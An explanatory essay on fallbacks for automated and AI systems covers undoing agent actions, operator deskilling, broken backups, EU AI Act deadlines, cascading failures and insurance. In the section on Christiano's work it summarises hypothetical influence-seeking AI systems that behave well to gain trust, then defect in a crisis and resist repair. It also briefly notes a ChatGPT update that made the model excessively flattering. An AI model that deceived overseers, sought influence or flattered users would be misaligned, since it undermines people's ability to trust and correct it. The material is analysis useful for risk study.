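An operator can give an AI agent more freedom if someone can undo its mistakes. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully undoing an action: someone has a complete record of the previous state, the agent or its user has permission to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. For example, deleting a public message doesn't fully undo the post if people have already read it.

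Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that AI agents can use into five classes by how easily someone could undo their effects. They put 333 in the lowest class, for tools that only read information, and 115 in the highest, for tools whose effects nobody can undo. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched. Most of the others put the tool in a higher class. People evidently can't always tell from a tool's description whether its effects are reversible.

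Restoring an old copy can cause new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file removed the agent's change but also erased work that someone had added later. A more careful method kept the later work if it was in a separate paragraph and left the file alone if the edits overlapped.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that engineers can always roll back an agent's memory but can only partly undo its effects on the world. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair. For more reversible work, an agent can proceed in small steps. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, a system that saves the state before each set of repairs and keeps a list of its actions. If the repairs make things worse, another agent undoes them in reverse order.

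Requiring approval for every risky action takes a lot of human time. Waghmare and Sufi applied one such rule to records of 1,209 ordinary agent tasks, and it would have required 1,904 approvals, or about 1.6 per task. At 100,000 tasks a day and 30 seconds per approval, people would spend about 1,300 hours a day on approvals.

Developers can also roll back the AI model itself. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company restored the previous version within days of the release, and the rollback took about 24 hours. A rollback removes only the faults that the update introduced, and it doesn't reverse decisions that the faulty version has already made. The operator has to keep the earlier version ready to run and compatible with current data.

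### When everyone needs help at once

Suppose a company has 1,000 driverless cars. Each asks a remote operator for help once every two hours, and each request takes two minutes. Every hour, that makes 500 requests and 1,000 minutes of work, enough to keep about 17 operators busy. The company would need a few more, since requests sometimes bunch together by chance.

During an event that affects all the cars, such as a blackout, each car might request help every ten minutes. The cars would then send 6,000 requests an hour, which would create 12,000 minutes of work and require 200 operators.

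If only 17 operators are on duty, they can answer about 510 requests an hour. Suppose each car drives for ten minutes after getting help and then stops until an operator answers its next request. Even with the operators working at their usual speed, the average wait would eventually reach about an hour and three-quarters, and more than 900 of the 1,000 cars would be stopped at any time.

Companies therefore need enough fallback capacity to handle the most requests that could plausibly arrive at once. They can train other employees to help in an emergency, or reduce the number of requests, as Waymo did after the San Francisco blackout.

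The same shortage can arise across organisations, for example if a hundred water utilities rely on the same firm's ten chemists to step in when their AI systems fail.

### Why human takeover is difficult

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people are an unreliable fallback for automated systems. Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate, including taking over when the system fails.

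Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and mental skill to work out what has gone wrong. Manual skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may control it like a beginner. The operator also needs more skill than in normal operation, because automation tends to fail in unusual conditions. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, since their operators get the least practice.

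The crash of Air France Flight 447 shows how hard a sudden takeover can be. On June 1, 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its speed. The speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual automatic protection against a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, so two copilots were at the controls.

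The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed, lost speed and stalled. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never regained control. The plane hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, found that both copilots of Air France Flight 447 had noticed that the speed readings were wrong, but neither called for the relevant procedure. They had not practised the procedure or manual flying at high altitude. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* quotes the investigators' conclusion that failed attempts to understand the problem and the breakdown of teamwork "fed on each other". The stall warning added to the confusion because it stopped when the measured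 speed fell so low that the computers treated the data as invalid, and it could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

The crash is weaker evidence that automation had eroded the copilots' skills, because nobody had trained them for this situation at high altitude. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and landed safely. But the crash supports Bainbridge's warning that automation can hand over control just when the job becomes hardest.

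### Whether AI causes doctors to lose skill

In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues tried to measure loss of skill among doctors who use AI in colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the large intestine. The AI can highlight possible adenomas, growths that sometimes develop into cancer.

A study at four centres in Poland that introduced AI in late 2021 compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

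A fall of 6 points means doctors found adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000, so if the AI had been unavailable, they might have done worse than before they started using it.

The study can't establish that AI caused the drop, because it didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or continue without it. Something else may have changed between the two periods. Critics pointed out that the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. The heavier workload might have made the doctors less thorough. The patients may also have differed, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for some patient characteristics.

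The results with AI are also puzzling, because doctors who used it in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it in the first. A change in workload or patients could explain this, but so could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill they have practised thousands of times. They may instead have become less attentive when the AI wasn't there to prompt them, which would be easier to reverse.

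### What drills and regular manual work achieve

Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Evidence from aviation suggests that practice helps, but the type of practice matters.

In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues watched 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. An hour of steering by hand may therefore do little to preserve the skills operators need to diagnose a fault.

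Drills can also become too predictable. In an earlier experiment, Casner and colleagues found that pilots handled emergencies well when they happened just as in training, but less reliably when the same emergencies came as a surprise. Annemarie Landman and colleagues reported in 2018 that pilots who practised varied, unannounced failures handled a new surprise better than pilots who practised the same failures in a predictable way. After the Air France crash, French investigators recommended more realistic exercises and better simulators, according to Flying magazine.

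Bainbridge recognised that simulators can only reproduce faults that someone has thought of. Regular manual work instead exposes staff to real conditions. If a water utility turned off its dosing model for one day a month, four crews could each run the plant by hand three times a year, though they might never practise with ash in the water. The utility would also find out whether the manual controls still worked, but it would give up the model's benefits on about 3% of days.

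### How fallbacks fail

A backup can be broken for years without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it. Suppose a hidden fault appears on average once every ten years, and staff test the backup once a year. A fault then lasts about six months on average before a test reveals it, so the backup is broken about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%. After ten years without a test, the chance that the backup is broken is about 63%.

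The software company GitLab learned this in January 2017, when an engineer accidentally deleted its main database. Staff found that none of the company's five methods of backing up or copying data had worked properly. They recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer had happened to make about six hours earlier. Testing a fallback can also be dangerous. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster began during a test of emergency power. Tests are safer when run at one site at a time, during a quiet period, with another fallback ready.

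A backup can also share the fault that disables the main system. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996, the main guidance unit and its backup ran the same software. They shut down within a tenth of a second of each other because the software was converting a number to a format too small to hold it. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

Two suppliers can rely on the same AI model or cloud service, and the repair crew may also depend on the service that has failed. When a faulty update disabled the network of the Canadian telecoms company Rogers in July 2022, more than 12 million customers lost service, and engineers struggled to reach the equipment because their remote access ran over the same network.

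Other fallbacks disappear because they cost money. Shelby describes a bank whose AI assistant answers customers' questions, with a staffed call centre as backup. If the bank cuts the centre's staff, its emergency plan may still list the centre as the backup even though too few people are left to do the work. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if it exists on paper but the organisation has let it deteriorate. A bank could create the same problem by scrapping its old rule-based fraud checks after an AI model replaces them.

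In 2010, the US Coast Guard switched off Loran-C, a working network of radio stations that ships and aircraft could use as a backup for navigation if satellite signals failed. The government expected to save $190 million over five years. In 2018, Congress passed a law calling for a new land-based backup for GPS time signals, subject to funding.

Cutting a fallback usually looks sensible until someone needs it. Suppose a backup crew costs $1 million a year and prevents a $100 million loss once every 20 years. On average, the crew prevents $5 million in losses a year, but a manager who dismisses it will appear to have saved money in 19 years out of 20. If the loss would fall mostly on the public, the company has even less reason to keep the crew.

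### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says developers may achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so the act does not require a backup. *Recital 75* of the act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, explains that a fail-safe plan could safely interrupt a system when it meets anomalies or leaves set boundaries.

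The act also requires human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to override its output and to stop it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. They must also stay aware of automation bias. A stop button is less useful for a hospital or power grid, which needs another way to keep its service running.

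None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late:

| High-risk systems | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Certain uses listed in the act, including safety components in water, gas and electricity supply and road traffic | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

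For aircraft, cars and machinery, regulators instead build the act's requirements into each industry's rules. The act doesn't cover AI that governments use exclusively for military purposes.

The 2026 regulation also narrows what counts as a safety component. A system that only improves performance or efficiency doesn't qualify, and the provider determines the system's intended purpose. The provider of a water-dosing model might therefore present it as a way to save chemicals and argue that the requirements don't apply, even though a wrong dose could make people ill.

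Systems already in use when the requirements take effect are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. A private water company that replaces the AI model inside an existing product could lose the exemption, depending on whether the replacement counts as a significant change.

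## How large the losses could become

Nobody has yet traced a catastrophe to a brittle failure of an AI model. The argument that one could happen is that when a model works well, people stop maintaining the alternatives. For example, a water utility whose dosing model works well has less reason each year to pay for chemists and manual controls. The chemists retire, the supplier stops making hand-operated valves, and the local college closes the course that trained new chemists. The utility could have returned to manual dosing within days in the second year, but might need years to do so by the fifteenth.

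Its neighbours make the same savings, many of them with the same model. Then a rare event, such as ash in every reservoir in a region, takes all of them outside the model's competence in the same week. The model may be no worse than it was in the second year, but the same mistake now does far more damage because nobody can take over.

### Christiano's correlated automation failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied this argument to a whole society. He imagined a world that has automated much of its economy, police and military, and eventually "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack pushes a few automated systems outside the conditions their training covered, and they fail. Their failures enlarge the original shock, which pushes more systems into unfamiliar conditions. People also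 start to fail, out of fear and because the incentives that normally guide them have broken down.

In Christiano's cascade, a failed system passes unfamiliar inputs to other systems, much as a failed power line passes its load to other lines. For example, if a town lost its water, residents might rush to buy bottled water. A bank's fraud model might block their cards because its training data included no such spending. The supermarkets' ordering software might then cancel deliveries because sales had collapsed. The failure could spread this way even though the systems share no model or supplier.

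Christiano also doubted that the world would get enough warning. If institutions are good at fixing small failures, they may never see the medium-sized ones that would lead them to pay for expensive protection. Reducing dependence on brittle machines might take a large and costly effort, which is hard to justify while the machines work.

The original post ties this cascade to a separate claim about hidden aims. Christiano feared that training could produce systems that seek influence, which would behave well while that earned them trust, then stop when a crisis offered them more influence. The accidental cascade doesn't need this claim, since unfamiliar inputs are enough to cause the failures. But the conclusion is weaker without it, because machines that break by accident don't resist repair. For Christiano, the main difference from an ordinary accident was that people would afterwards face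 capable systems they probably couldn't get rid of.

The post describes how things could go wrong but offers no data. In a comment below it, Christiano wrote that the median outcome was for people to avoid catastrophe. Later research has found that the errors of different AI models tend to coincide, which supports one part of the account. There is no large modern example of the cascade. The closest is the Flash Crash of 2010, in which one program's sales created conditions that other programs made worse. It lasted less than an hour.

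### Perrow's normal accidents and the critics

In *Normal Accidents* (1999 edition), Charles Perrow argues that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways that its designers didn't foresee and its operators can't work out in time, and a tightly coupled system has little slack. Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a small fault grew into a crisis while the operators misunderstood what was happening.

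On this theory, safety devices can backfire because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986. The joints in its booster rockets had a backup seal, but when the main seal failed, it caused the backup to fail too. Confidence in the backup had also helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather.

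Woods (2025) similarly reported that one automated system in an aircraft can hide another's misbehaviour, or compensate for it until the plane is in a state from which the crew struggles to recover. In the same way, if a monitor silently corrected a dosing model's small errors, the water would stay safe, but the model could get worse without anyone noticing until its errors were too large to correct.

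Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow about complexity but reject his claim that whole industries are doomed to have accidents. Flying is remarkably safe, and when they wrote, no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, although Perrow put both aircraft and nuclear weapons in his most dangerous category. Mining ranks low on his scale but has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that some of the rankings might have been inferred from the accident records they were supposed to explain. Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents and that its concepts are poorly defined.

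Other researchers studied "high reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers, and credited their safety to habits like constant attention to possible failures. Leveson and colleagues think these researchers also overlooked the engineering. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before anyone is in danger.

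Coupling is therefore a design choice, and utilities can loosen it by installing a model's updates on different days. But looser designs are often less efficient, so competition encourages tighter coupling.

### Early failure and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against catastrophe in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and they expect people to keep control of it.

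They argue that brittle systems fail early. Organisations try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a lack of common sense should show up while the stakes are low. Markets and regulators then punish careless companies. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Cruise, another aggressive robotaxi developer, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo.

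This process works well for common faults but can't remove a fault whose trigger hasn't occurred yet. A large fleet may also have less experience than it seems. A hundred utilities that use a model for two years gain 200 utility-years of experience. If ash reached each utility's reservoir independently in one year out of ten, some utilities would almost certainly have encountered it. But if ash reaches the whole region at once in one year out of ten, the chance that any utility has encountered it is only 19%, because their experience all covers the same two years.

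Success at a small scale can also mislead. Waymo's rule that its cars ask a remote worker for confirmation was safe for its early fleet but jammed streets when the fleet was large. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, looked for common causes in *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. They conclude that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift into disaster. Three famous disasters are enough to show that this can happen, but they can't show how often it does.

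Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that institutions adopt AI slowly where errors are costly. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Organisations have good reason to be cautious, since a widely used tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

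The evidence from finance and utilities in 2026 mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Few UK financial firms give AI agents broad autonomy, and power and water companies mainly use AI for advice and forecasting. But the Pentagon now aims to adopt new models within 30 days, and Narayanan and Kapoor excluded military AI from their analysis.

Slow adoption also delays dependence but does not prevent it. Electricity took decades to transform factories, and few cities could now manage for long without it. Gradual change can make the loss of old skills harder to notice, because the last people who have them retire one at a time. Slow adoption does allow time to build and test fallbacks, if someone pays for them.

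### Whether people would do better

People make shared mistakes too, like the investors who trusted faulty credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis and the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment. So it would be unfair to compare AI's correlated errors with the independent errors of an imaginary workforce.

AI may also prevent more accidents than it causes, especially if models keep improving at their present pace. Suppose a hundred towns face a flood full of ash. If chemists set the doses by hand, each town has a 5% chance of a serious mistake, independently of the others. A model shared by all the towns has a 1% chance of failing, but if it fails, it fails in every town.

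| | Chemists | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of towns without safe water | 5 | 1 |
| Chance that at least half the towns lose it together | Practically zero | 1% |

On average, the model is five times safer. It does more expected harm only if losing a hundred towns at once is more than five times as bad as losing the same number on separate occasions. That could be true, because a town affected alone can borrow tankers and crews from its neighbours, but it isn't obvious. If better training cut the model's failure rate to 0.1%, losing the towns together would have to be more than fifty times as bad for the model to do more expected harm. If the chemists had all learned from the same faulty manual, they would no longer be better than the model at avoiding a regional failure.

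This supports using the model more strongly than it supports dismissing the chemists. Utilities that keep a chemist on call and a separate chlorine meter can have the model's lower average losses and a smaller risk of losing every town.

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. Their proposals include early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, and competition between AI suppliers. They oppose limiting advanced AI to a few companies, partly because applications built on the same model share its weaknesses. They compare this to the 2000s, when worms spread through the many computers that ran Windows.

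They also make an exception to their optimism for very large companies. Carelessness normally drives a company out of business, but a big enough company could take much of society down with it. Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on all of them. They consider such concentration of power a bigger problem than AI accidents, so they emphasise decentralisation as well as resilience.

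### An illustrative estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of catastrophic AI risk because there is no record of similar events and no precise model to calculate from. The figures below are invented, only to show which assumptions matter most.

Suppose that an event capable of making many systems fail together occurs once every two years on average. Operators miss the problem 20% of the time, and the fallback fails 10% of the time. The chance of an uncontrolled shared failure in a given year is

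0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

Now suppose that the event also damages the fallback. The storm that washes ash into the reservoirs floods the roads, so the chemists can't reach the plants, and the fallback fails 80% of the time:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08, or 8%.

The chance of at least one such failure over 20 years rises from about 18% to 81%. The table shows how other changes affect the yearly figure.

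| Assumption | Yearly chance |
|---|---|
| All steps independent | 1% |
| Triggers half as frequent | 0.5% |
| Operators miss half as many problems | 0.5% |
| Trigger disables the fallback 80% of the time | 8% |
| Trigger also blinds the monitors, so operators miss 60% of problems | 24% |

Halving any single figure halves the risk, while dependence between the steps multiplies it by 8 or 24. Operators would have to cut the share of problems they miss from 20% to 2.5% to make up for the damaged fallback through better detection alone.

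The correct calculation for any such chain is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where A is the trigger, B is the failure to detect it and C is the failure of the fallback. The last term is the chance that the fallback fails on a day when the trigger has struck and nobody has noticed. A drill on a quiet Tuesday measures something else. Dung and Mai (2025) make a related point about safety techniques for AI, arguing that several layers of protection work only to the extent that their failures are uncorrelated.

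Dependence can also lower the risk. If smoke from a wildfire prompts staff to check the water, they might overlook only 5% of problems. With an intact fallback, the yearly risk would then fall to 0.25%.

In this estimate, the risk can also grow without anyone noticing. If the utilities gradually lose their chemists, the chance that the fallback fails could climb from 10% to 80% without any change in the model. The chance of a decade without a shared failure would be 90% at the lower risk and 43% at the higher one, so a clean record would be only weak evidence that the risk is still low.

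An uncontrolled failure is not in itself a catastrophe. If repair crews restored service within days after 19 out of 20 failures, the yearly chance of an outage lasting weeks would be 0.05% in the independent case and 0.4% with the damaged fallback. Both figures would be higher if the same event also kept the crews away.

### Why an outage does not imply extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 8, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes: the death of every human, a collapse of civilisation, and the loss of human influence over the future. It also separates the steps between widespread disruption and the end of humanity, which some accounts of AI risk pass over quickly.

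To cause the largest losses, a failure would have to spread widely, continue despite every attempt to stop it, and become a civilisation-scale catastrophe that humanity did not survive or recover from. Each step needs its own evidence. For example, proof that AI models share errors supports the claim that failures could spread, but it doesn't help show whether survivors could rebuild.

It would be especially hard for such a failure to cause extinction, because people live all over the world and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees. An accident that kills by interrupting services does the least harm to those who rely on them least. Predictions of irreversible collapse are also hard to support, because a society that hasn't recovered after 20 years may still recover later. Anyone predicting such a collapse has to explain what would permanently stop the survivors from rebuilding.

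Sienicki and Sienicki express the distinction as

P(permanent outcome through catastrophe) = p × (1 − Q).

Here p is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes if one happens. No values are given for p or Q. If p were 0.1% a year and Q were 99%, the chance of a permanent outcome would be one in 100,000 a year. Most of the evidence about uneven competence concerns p. Q depends on stored food, surviving knowledge, and people's ability to organise repairs when communications are down.

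An accident could lower Q by starting a nuclear war, for example if two warning systems misread each other. The war would harm even people who had never depended on AI. Christiano's influence-seeking systems would also lower Q because they could oppose recovery, but that would not be an accident.

People might permanently lose influence without any disaster. As they hand over more decisions to AI systems, switching the systems off could become so disruptive that the legal right to do so means little. Dependence alone doesn't mean the loss is permanent, because people might still be able to rebuild the alternatives, but it does make accidents harder to stop. For example, a grid operator who suspects a fault in a model may leave it running if turning it off would certainly cause a blackout.

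### How insurers treat shared AI losses

Insurers have a financial reason to estimate rare losses accurately, but they struggle to price shared AI failures. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $10 million because of an AI error. The expected cost is $100 million a year, or $10,000 per client. If the losses are independent, the insurer will have more than 20 claims in a year, costing over $200 million, only about once in 600 years.

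If all the clients use the same model and lose money only when it fails, the expected cost is unchanged. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and, once in 1,000 years, owes $100 billion. Premiums that cover only the average cost would leave it bankrupt when that happens. The insurer also can't learn from experience how often the model fails, because decades without a claim are likely whether it fails once in 100 years or once in 1,000.

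*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Some insurers now sell cover for particular AI errors, with limits of $25 million at Armilla and $50 million at AIUC, both specialist firms. Knight Capital's software error in 2012 cost more than nine times the larger limit. No product in the study publicly offered to cover losses that hit many clients at once because of a failure at a shared AI provider.

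Other insurers are withdrawing AI coverage. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard wording from the data company Verisk that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers might absorb a very large AI loss at one client, but can't readily price one mistake by an AI provider that affects many clients at once.

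These exclusions are evidence of uncertainty more than of high risk. An insurer may refuse to cover a very unlikely loss because it can't tell how unlikely the loss is. The availability of cover is also a poor guide to how often things go wrong. In a companion study of 3,054 reported AI incidents, Leung's team found none involving model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change), although seven products were advertised as covering it. The comparison relies mostly on public descriptions of policies, and the contracts may cover more or less than those descriptions suggest.

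Leung and colleagues expect customers to protect themselves first by using more than one AI provider and negotiating promises of compensation. Companies in the same industry might then pool their risks. Investors could also take on some of the risk, as they already do for hurricanes, through catastrophe bonds, which pay out when a defined event occurs. But nobody has agreed on what event would trigger an AI bond, because the length of a provider's outage may have little to do with its customers' losses. Governments could cover the most extreme losses, as the United States does for terrorism, but no shared AI failure has yet been costly enough to force them to consider it.
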